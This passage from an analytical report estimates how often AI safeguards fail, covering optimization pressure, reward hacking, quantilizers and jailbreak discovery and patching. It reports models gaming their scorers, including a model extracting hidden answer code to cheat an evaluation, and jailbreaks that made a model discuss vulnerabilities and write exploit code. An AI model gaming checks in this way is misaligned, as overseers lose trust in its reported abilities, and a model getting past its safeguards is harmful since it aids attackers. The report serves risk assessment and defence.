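A safeguard's failure rate can also rise when nobody is attacking it. Developers often use a program to score a model's outputs, then keep only the highest-scoring one or train the model to produce more like it. If the scorer has a flaw, this process favours outputs that exploit it. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search, selection or training process favours outputs that score well.

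*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how this happens in programming. Developers score a model's program by running tests on it. The model can pass by writing a correct program, or by writing one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Training reinforces both equally. Researchers call the second method reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

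Reward hacking differs from an attack in intent, knowledge and feedback. An attacker wants a harmful result, usually knows something about the safeguard, and changes approach after a failure. A program that picks the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has no such goal, contains no information about the flaw, and compares outputs the model wrote without feedback. Training does use feedback, because each round of scores changes what the model writes next, but it does not require anyone to want the harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, points out that a large and varied set of options is bound to include some that act like an adversary's strategies.

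The analyst's job should be easier when there is no attacker. She can often find out how many outputs the program compares, just as she can measure the temperature in a chip's cabinet. If she also knows how much a given amount of selection can raise a failure rate, she can correct a rate measured without selection.

### Choosing the best of n outputs

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n outputs independently and a scorer picks one. Suppose each output is dangerous with probability p. The chosen output can be dangerous only if at least one of the n is, so its probability of being dangerous is at most

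1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

This formula also applies to an attacker's repeated attempts, but here it gives only an upper limit, because a failure also requires the scorer to pick the dangerous output. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and n = 1,000, the limit is 9.5%.

The same factor of n limits how much more likely any single output can become. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derive the exact distribution of the chosen output when no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the probability that a random output scores no higher than output y, and G the probability that it scores lower. Then F − G is the original probability of y, and the scorer picks y with probability

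Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹).

The second bracket has n terms, none of them above 1, so selection makes y at most n times as likely.

How close the rate comes to the limit depends on how the dangerous outputs score. The table compares three invented scorers for a model whose outputs each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.

| Outputs compared (n) | Dangerous outputs score highest | Dangerous outputs spread evenly through the top tenth | Score unrelated to danger |
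|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

With the second scorer, the rate levels off after rising tenfold, because dangerous outputs score no higher than the other outputs in the top tenth. An analyst who doesn't know which scorer she has must assume it is the first.

Scoring errors may become a problem at large n, because a scorer can be accurate on typical outputs but inaccurate on unusual ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the chosen outputs become less typical as n grows. Testing the scorer on typical outputs is therefore a poor way to estimate its errors on the outputs it will pick.

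### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits this risk. It starts from a base distribution of actions, for example one weighted by how likely a person would be to take each action. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Her main result, given in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), is that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The factor is 10 for the top 10% of actions and 100 for the top 1%.

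The quantilizer discards every action outside the top fraction q and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If costs are never negative, their average can't rise by more than the same factor. When a dangerous action has a cost of 1 and any other has a cost of 0, the average cost is the failure rate, so the same limit applies to it. With q = 0.001 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit is 10%, close to the 9.5% for the best of 1,000.

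The bound holds no matter how flawed the ranking is, so it is attractive for a fault tree. But the analyst has to know the expected cost under the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate it. It also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes three decisions in a row, each with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. MIRI says ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

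### What KL divergence allows

Training has no single n for an analyst to record. Researchers usually describe how far it has changed a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the probability of output x before training and P(x) its probability afterwards, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero if training has changed nothing. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to the original.

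The divergence is an average over all outputs, so it can stay small while one rare event becomes vastly more common. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from p to a is to scale up every output that belongs to the event by the same factor, and scale down all the others by another. This costs

a × log(a/p) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)].

For p = 0.000001 and a = 0.41, the first term is 5.30 and the second is −0.31, for a total of about 5 nats. With a divergence of 5 nats, an event's rate can therefore rise from one in a million to 41%.

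Best-of-n selection can raise an event's rate far less with the same divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that it diverges from the original model by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5 nats for n = 400. The next table gives the highest possible rate for an event with a base rate of one in a million.

| Divergence | Highest rate under any change | Comparable best-of-n | Highest rate under best-of-n |
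|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | n = 6 | 0.0006% |
| 5 nats | 41% | n = 400 | 0.04% |
| 10 nats | 76% | n = 60,000 | 5.8% |

At 5 nats, the two limits differ by a factor of about 1,000. An analyst who knows only the divergence has to use the higher limit. To guarantee that the event's probability stays below 0.1%, a developer would have to keep the divergence under 0.006 nats, which leaves little room for training to improve anything.

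KL limits work better against outputs that the original model would almost never write. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for high-scoring text that found a sequence to which Llama 2-chat gave a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A broad category such as "wrong answers that sound confident" has a much higher base rate, so making it common takes much less divergence.

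A scorer's errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values occur more often than any exponential decline would allow. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with such errors, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward at a divergence close to zero while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and this extreme case can't occur if the scorer has a maximum score. A maximum score doesn't prevent the increases in the table, because those concern only how often an event happens.

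These limits show what a change of a given size could do, and training may do much less harm. For a fixed penalty β per nat of divergence, Beirami and colleagues give the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, which comes from multiplying each output's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1. If exploiting a flaw earns one extra point of reward and all other outputs score the same, the odds of an exploit rise by a factor of exp(1/β). With a base rate of one in a million, the exploit rate is 0.015% for 1/β = 5, 2.2% for 1/β = 10 and 77% for 1/β = 15. A tester who stopped at 1/β = 5 would see exploits only rarely and might not expect how common they become at 1/β = 15.

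The choice of the original model matters too. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that when the original model predicts what a trusted person or system would do, limiting divergence from it doesn't reliably control an advanced agent. According to the paper, current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the theory is relevant in practice.

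### The curves of Gao and colleagues

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how optimizing against a flawed scorer affects quality. Collecting enough human ratings to compare with the scorer's would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

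The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the divergence at its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

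Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may continue to reward length when the extra text adds nothing. Random errors in the scorer can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then true quality rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so it keeps improving.

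They also found that KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. They noted that a well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They advised caution about extrapolating to more capable models, which might manipulate the scorer.

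*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how much optimization the scorer's training data can support. In their model and experiments, the gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. Ten times as many would increase the logarithm from 12.6 to 14.9, which would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 9%.

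These curves measure average quality, so an analyst can't use them to estimate the probability of failure. Average quality may still be rising while the probability of a disastrous output increases from one in a million to one in a thousand.

### How often models exploit flawed scoring

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured failures more directly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models, using a verifier to predict which of N possible actions would work best. In one group of human-safety tasks with a flawed verifier, raising N from 30 to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and increased safety violations from 10% to 18%.

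That group was selected because it showed a strong effect. Over all 60 cases, raising N from 1 to 75 reduced violations from 10.3% to 9.1% with flawed verifiers and to 4.5% with a perfect one. On average, the flaws removed most of the safety benefit of selection but did not make the robot less safe than at N = 1.

Other results also show that more selection doesn't always do harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that accuracy fell with larger n on some datasets and rose steadily on another. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns: quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. An analyst who tests only a few small values of n can't tell which pattern applies.

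Training can produce larger changes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could cheat, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming exercises. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of reward hacking rose from 0.04 before training to 0.41 after fine-tuning on synthetic examples followed by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.03 after fine-tuning to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. By the formula above, a rise from 0.04 to 0.41 can be achieved with a divergence of only 0.67 nats on those exercises, so a limit of 5 nats would not necessarily have prevented it.

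A better scorer can delay or reduce the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, using either a weak or a strong AI model to score answers against a list of criteria. On an independent medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak scorer peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong scorer was still improving at the end of training, although its scorer also kept marking some criteria as met when they weren't.

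The hacking rate can also level off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) doubled training from 400 to 800 steps on an easy set of programming problems, and the hacking rate hardly changed. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every flaw eventually becomes dominant, or that a rising rate will reach 100%.

Researchers disagree about how much training adds to what a model already does, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reviews both sides. Plesner and colleagues found that when up to 20% of a scorer's verdicts were randomly wrong, final performance stayed within one point of that reached with a correct scorer. Zhang found signs that the wrong programs a model writes after training are ones it already wrote before. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues found that systematic scoring errors could slow learning, stop it or make performance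 collapse.

Part of the disagreement may come from whether the errors in the reward are random or systematic. Random errors reward different wrong answers each time, so they don't reliably reinforce any one kind of mistake, whereas a systematic error rewards the same mistake every time, much as a software fault appears whenever its conditions are met. Zhang's finding is also compatible with a large rise in the failure rate. If the original model makes a mistake once in 10,000 answers and the trained model makes it once in ten, the trained model inherited the mistake but makes it 1,000 times as often.

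### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates advanced AI, could not reliably measure a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model exploited flaws in the scoring. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

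METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The estimate of the time horizon then depended on how METR counted those attempts:

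- As failures, which is METR's usual rule: 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Left out: 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes: more than 270 hours.

None of the three figures measures what the model could do if it followed the rules. Counting cheating as failure assumes an honest attempt would have failed, and counting it as success assumes an honest attempt would have succeeded. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of competing models.

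Analysts of diesel generators could state what they counted as a failure. Here the choice of definition changes the estimate more than twentyfold, which exceeds the factor of ten that reactor analysts accepted. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so this rate isn't a fixed property of the model. METR tested a finished model, so the evaluation doesn't show how the rate grew with training.

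### When the bounds give a usable failure probability

An analyst can use the best-of-n bound to put a number in a fault tree if the model stays the same, the developer records n, and the analyst has measured the base rate on the kinds of request the system will receive. Publishing the estimate doesn't change it. Replacing the scorer may change the actual rate, but the bound still holds because it covers the worst possible scorer.

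The base rate is often the hardest quantity to establish. If 3,000 unselected outputs contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on p is about 1 in 1,000, and the corresponding limit for the best of 1,000 is 63%. Lowering that second limit to 1% requires checking about 300,000 outputs and finding no failures.

Testing the selected outputs directly is usually easier. If 300 of them contain no failure, the 95% upper limit is again about 1%. The model still has to write 300,000 outputs, 1,000 for each selection, but people need to check only 300. But the result applies only to the scorer and the n in that test, whereas the bound would remain valid if the developer later switched to a worse scorer.

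The bound is also too low if some selection went unrecorded. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, keeps the one that the scorer ranks highest, and then uses best-of-1,000 selection. The failure rate can then be up to 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 times the average base rate of the 20 versions. If that average is 1 in 10,000, the limit exceeds 1, so it doesn't constrain the failure rate. An agent that rewrites its work until it passes a test adds further selection, as does a user who keeps asking for another answer.

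After training, the analyst can measure the finished model's failure rate, so she doesn't need to know how much optimization took place. But she needs a new measurement after every training run, and she can't get it from the scorer whose errors she is looking for. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for automated scorers that either accept or reject an answer. The training records would look the same whether all the answers the scorer accepted were correct or some were wrong, so no analysis of those records could reveal the errors.

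Correct answers can become less common even as the acceptance rate rises. If acceptance goes from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong goes from 5% to 35%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 57% to 52%. Moya and colleagues recommend audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of accepted answers is correct. They also use the audits to adjust training, which in their experiments reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

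An independent audit is especially important if the developer also uses the scorer as a filter. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are faulty and the filter misses 5% of those, so 0.5% of all answers are faulty and reach users. After the developer trains the model against the filter, only 2% of its answers are faulty, but the filter misses 75% of them because training has favoured the faults it can't detect. Now 1.5% of all answers are faulty and reach users, three times as many as before. An AND gate that still used the old 5% miss rate would give 0.1%.

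## Jailbreaks that are found once, shared and patched

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and it works for everyone who has it until the developer blocks it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, British and American government testers, and published research. Each is a template that a user can apply to a new request without an AI model's help. Using someone else's template takes far less skill than finding one, which may take an expert many hours.

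A fixed chance of success per attempt is a poor model of jailbreaks that are shared and then patched. Suppose 100 people attack a system every day, and 9% of all attempts succeed in the long run. If the attempts were independent, about nine people would succeed each day, and a day without any success would come about once in 12,000 days. If everyone uses the same jailbreak, all 100 succeed on the days it works and none succeed on other days. A tester with a copy of the latest jailbreak would report an attack success rate of 0% or 100%, depending on the day.

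### The share of time a safeguard is broken

Engineers have a measure for equipment that fails, stays out of action and returns to service after a repair. Its unavailability is the share of time it spends in the failed state. If a safeguard holds for an average time D before someone discovers and shares a jailbreak, and the repair then takes an average time R, each cycle lasts D + R, and

unavailability = R / (D + R).

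With 30 days to discovery and 3 days to repair, this is 3/33, or 9.1%. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so making the safeguard twice as hard to break helps exactly as much as repairing it twice as fast:

| Time to discovery | Repair time | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 days | 9.1% |
| 60 days | 3 days | 4.8% |
| 30 days | 1.5 days | 4.8% |

The repair time starts when the jailbreak begins to circulate, which may be well before the developer hears of it. If the developer takes two of the three days to notice the jailbreak and one to patch it, halving the patching time would reduce the unavailability only to 7.7%, while halving the time to notice would reduce it to 6.3%.

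The UK AI Security Institute points out that when a model's weights are openly released, the developer no longer hosts the model and can't patch it, and users can switch off any separate filters. If someone finds a jailbreak after 30 days, the model is broken for 92% of its first year and 97% of its first three years, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. The developer can release a better version, but that doesn't change the copies people already have.

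### What an attacker can change

The 9.1% applies to someone who tries the latest shared jailbreak at a random moment. An attacker who follows the forums can wait for a new jailbreak, just as he could wait for a filter to go out of service, and his chance of success is then close to 1.

Sharing may lead many people to make their attempts while a jailbreak works, even if they don't plan to. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing jailbreaks, to track the popularity of prompts through 2023, and found that different prompts dominated at different times. Its simplified model of users assumes that some pick the prompts with the most votes and others pick those gaining votes. If the safeguard is broken 9.1% of the time and sharing makes attempts ten times as frequent during that time, half of all attempts succeed. An analyst who multiplied the number of attempts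 by 9.1% would underestimate the number of successes by a factor of more than five.

When some jailbreaks stay secret, a safeguard's unavailability depends on which ones an attacker has. Suppose that one jailbreak in ten stays secret and works for 180 days, while the developer repairs the others in three days. The average repair time rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 180 = 20.7 days. The safeguard is then broken 41% of the time for an attacker who has every jailbreak, and 5% of the time for one who has only the shared ones. The developer can calculate only the 5% figure from her records, because they don't include jailbreaks she never discovered.

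A patch may also block only one variant of a jailbreak. If half of all patches leave a gap that somebody finds within a day, the average time to discovery falls from 30 days to 15.5 and the unavailability rises to 16%. The formula assumes that the search starts over after every repair, but attackers keep what they learned from the last jailbreak.

A single model can have hundreds of jailbreak variants. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each patch took three days, patching Grok's one at a time would take more than three and a half years. One good fix would probably block many of them at once, but until the developer finds one,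 blocking only the jailbreak in the news doesn't restore the system to a working state.

According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute broke an earlier version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours.

FAR.AI also warns that an attacker refused by one model can switch to another. If four equally useful systems were each broken 9.1% of the time, independently, at least one would be broken 32% of the time. If one developer halved its repair time, that figure would fall only to 28%.

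### How long shared jailbreaks have kept working

The best evidence on how long public jailbreaks keep working is old. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected jailbreak prompts from online communities and tested them on three versions of GPT-3.5, dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. Prompts from the major communities succeeded about as often on the second version as on the first. On the November version, 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time, including the prompts that had worked best on the earlier versions. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

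A prompt that was already public in March and failed in November therefore worked for between 104 and 250 days. If discovery takes 30 days, repair times that long would put the unavailability between 78% and 89%. The November version also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they came inside a blocked prompt. This suggests the model had learned to recognise the prompts themselves.

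*JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested jailbreaks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, nearly all of them became less effective around 16 February, when OpenAI updated the model. Three methods that generate new prompts automatically stayed relatively stable through the updates. GPT-4 changed less over the period. An analyst measuring repair time has to choose whether to count until one prompt stops working or until the method that produced it does.

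Developers also repair safeguards by replacing the model. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series, and attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. Smaller models often couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks, so some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

A newer model isn't always harder to attack, however. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with the same two kinds of attack. The success rate per attempt was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The time to discovery therefore won't necessarily be longer for the next release than for the last.

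These studies show that people shared jailbreaks and that the jailbreaks worked when researchers tried them. They don't measure how often anyone used one to cause harm. Votes on a website show interest, but many voters may only have been curious.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of how a jailbreak led it to withdraw a leading model in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities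 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Willison (2026), a software developer running a script to detect the suspension, lost access at 6:59 that evening, Pacific time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being out of service for 19 of its first 22 days. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) described the order as one of the furthest-reaching steps any government had taken in response to an AI model's capabilities.

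Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The 19 days are an upper limit on the repair time, because they include negotiations with the government. They also don't count as time in the failed state, since nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was offline. Switching off a hosted model ends the exposure within hours but shuts down the whole service, and it isn't an option for a model that people have downloaded.

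The case is also weak evidence about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic considered this one minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that judgement, although it reports that US government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Researchers found the jailbreak while testing the model, so the suspension isn't a case of observed misuse.

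The 99% figure covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, and other techniques may still get through. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Developers can also make a filter trigger less often. In August, Anthropic changed its biology filters so that they handed about 85% fewer conversations to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change may not have made the filters easier to break, but a July measurement of how long it takes to find a jailbreak applies to the older version.

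### Bounties and severity ratings

Bounty programmes pay people to report a jailbreak to the developer instead of sharing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000, made the programme permanent and private, and extended it to future models.

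Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the GPT-5.5 terms covers all prompts, findings and communications. This can keep a jailbreak out of circulation while OpenAI repairs it, provided nobody else finds it. But participants also can't publish how many jailbreaks they found or how long the repairs took, so an outside analyst can't estimate D or R from their work.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic set up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. The company promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe ones as soon as it had confirmed their severity, but it set no limit on how long repairs could take.

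Anthropic also drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that adds up four scores. One score rates how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Reviewers can raise the final rating if no fix is possible in the near term. The scale therefore accounts for both sharing and repair, which a success rate per attempt does not.

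The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published its own version of a framework for grading jailbreaks, which is open for comment until 21 December, and advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that it combines severity with a "likelihood" category, which covers how easy a jailbreak is to find and use. Likelihood is scored on a points scale, so an analyst can't use it as a probability in an AND gate. The ratings are also relative to what other tools can already do, so a jailbreak's rating may fall from one year to the next even though the safeguard is just as broken.

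### Software vulnerabilities as the best case

Software security has a large record of actual attacks, which the study of jailbreaks lacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), developed by FIRST, an international association of security teams, draws on such records. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a known vulnerability in the next 30 days. It uses information such as the vulnerability's age, the vendor, online mentions and any published exploit code, and updates every score daily.

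The 30-day window matters to anyone who puts a score into a fault tree. At a constant rate, a 30% probability over 30 days corresponds to 4.3 exploitations a year. An analyst who mistook the 30% for a one-year probability would get 0.36 a year, which is too low by a factor of 12.

The forecasts are far better than chance. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for version 5 on data from 4 May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. These figures come from Empirical Security, the company that produces the forecasts. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reported a higher score, 0.78, for version 3 on data from December 2022. The two tests used different vulnerabilities and attacks, so they don't show that the forecasts have become worse.

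In the 2023 study, version 2 scored 0.43. With a suitable threshold, it flagged 4% of all vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited 45.5% of those within 30 days, and these made up 44.8% of all the vulnerabilities they exploited. Such a list would be very useful to a security team that can repair only a few vulnerabilities.

A fault tree needs EPSS scores that are calibrated as well as ranked correctly, so that attackers exploit about 100 of every 1,000 vulnerabilities with a score of 0.1. If every score were half as large, the ranking would be the same, but any risk calculated from the scores would be wrong by a factor of two. Empirical Security says it improved the calibration in version 5, but outsiders can't fully check this because FIRST doesn't publish the underlying data or the model. A critique of an earlier version, published on the website of CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of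 vulnerabilities, raised the same concerns about opacity and the origin of the data.

EPSS shows that deliberate attacks can be regular enough to forecast when there are many targets and many attackers. Version 5 covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities, so a surprise in one hardly affects the average. The forecasts still depend on constant updating. According to SecurityBrief, vulnerability reports from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rose by 164% in the first quarter of 2026 because of AI-assisted searching. The list of known vulnerabilities is also incomplete, since on 5 October Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 vulnerabilities with a public advisory but no published entry.

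A forecast that is accurate for the whole population may also be a poor guide to one organisation's risk. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited vulnerabilities never appeared in more than one in 5,000 organisations. A vulnerability that attackers are almost certain to exploit somewhere may therefore pose little danger to a particular firm. EPSS doesn't use data on the firm's own defences either.

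For a hosted AI system, exploitation anywhere would be closer to the right quantity, because all users face the same safeguards and a jailbreak that works for one will often work for others. But EPSS only scores vulnerabilities that somebody has already found. A similar score for jailbreaks could estimate whether attackers will use a known one in the next month, which would help a developer decide what to patch first. It wouldn't estimate how long it will take someone to find the first jailbreak in a new system.

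Estimating that would require a record of many comparable systems. To check whether a 10% chance of a break in the first month is about right, an analyst would want perhaps 100 releases and would expect about ten to break in that time. If the leading developers together released 20 comparable models a year, collecting 100 would take five years. The first models in the record would have faced the attackers and tools of five years earlier.

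## How AI risk models and safety cases use attack data

A record of many comparable releases would take years to collect. Until it exists, an analyst has to describe a safeguard in her risk model with the attack data she has. She can do this in four ways:

- One probability: she enters an attack success rate, such as 2%, as the chance that the safeguard fails.
- An effort curve summed over the expected attackers: for each kind of attacker, she reads off the chance of a break at the effort he can afford and multiplies it by the number of such attackers.
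- Assumed success: she sets the failure probability to 1 for a determined attacker.
- A range: she enters the lowest and highest plausible values and checks whether her decision depends on which is right.

The table judges each of these by the three tests for a fault-tree input.

| Entry | Same result when measured again | Unaffected by a new design or by publication | Combines with other inputs |
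|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | Yes, with the same attacks | No | Only for attackers who don't adapt |
| Effort curve summed over attackers | Yes, for the same attackers and tools | No | Yes, if each attacker counts once |
| Assumed success | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Range | Yes, if it is wide enough | Only if it covers the attackers' response | Yes, if she also varies how strongly the inputs depend on one another |

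Assumed success passes all three tests because it involves no measurement. For the same reason, it assigns the same risk to a safeguard that takes ten minutes to break as to one that takes seven hours, so a developer can't use it to choose between them. The effort curve distinguishes them, but the developer has to remeasure it whenever the safeguard or the attackers' tools change.

### Summing over the attackers

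If n attackers of one kind can each afford effort e, and F is their effort curve, the expected number who break the safeguard is

Σ n × F(e), summed over all kinds of attacker.

This example assumes a population of 1,000 attackers, of whom 900 can spend 1 hour, 90 can spend 10 hours and 10 can spend 100 hours. It also assumes that the time to a break follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that F(e) = 1 − exp(−e/m). The first two means in the table match the UK AI Security Institute's results of 10 minutes and about 7 hours, and everything else is invented.

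| Mean time to a break | Successes among 900 with 1 hour | Among 90 with 10 hours | Among 10 with 100 hours | Share of all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 898 | 90 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 7 hours | 120 | 68 | 10 | 19.8% |
| 100 hours | 9 | 9 | 6 | 2.4% |

Raising the mean from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a 42-fold increase, reduces successes only fivefold. Raising it from 7 hours to 100, a 14-fold increase, reduces them eightfold. The most persistent 1% of attackers account for 5% of the successes against the 7-hour safeguard and about a quarter of those against the 100-hour one.

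Shortening the calculation by using only the average attacker would overstate the share of attackers who succeed. These attackers can spend 2.8 hours on average, and an attacker with exactly 2.8 hours would break the 7-hour safeguard with probability 33%, while the true share is 20%.

The result also depends on how long attackers are willing to work. With the 7-hour safeguard, 32% succeed if they all spend twice as long, and 78% succeed if they all spend ten times as long. This calculation no longer applies once someone shares a universal jailbreak.

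Attackers may also switch to another system. If half of them go directly to a rival's system that takes a mean of 10 minutes to break, about 60% of all attackers succeed, and only a sixth of those successes are on the 7-hour system. Even if the developer of the 7-hour system made its safeguard perfect, half of all attackers would still succeed.

How much an attacker loses by switching to another AI system depends on what that system can do. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines misuse uplift as the advantage that a strong model with safeguards gives an attacker over a weak model that complies with harmful requests. If the weak model completes 15% of a set of harmful tasks and attackers complete 40% with the strong one, the uplift is 25 percentage points. On tasks that the weak model can already do, an attacker gains almost nothing by breaking the strong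 model's safeguards.

The mean time is also uncertain, because the institute's 7 hours is a single observation. If break times are exponential, a 95% interval for the mean runs from about 2 to 280 hours, which puts the share of successful attackers between 1% and 47%.

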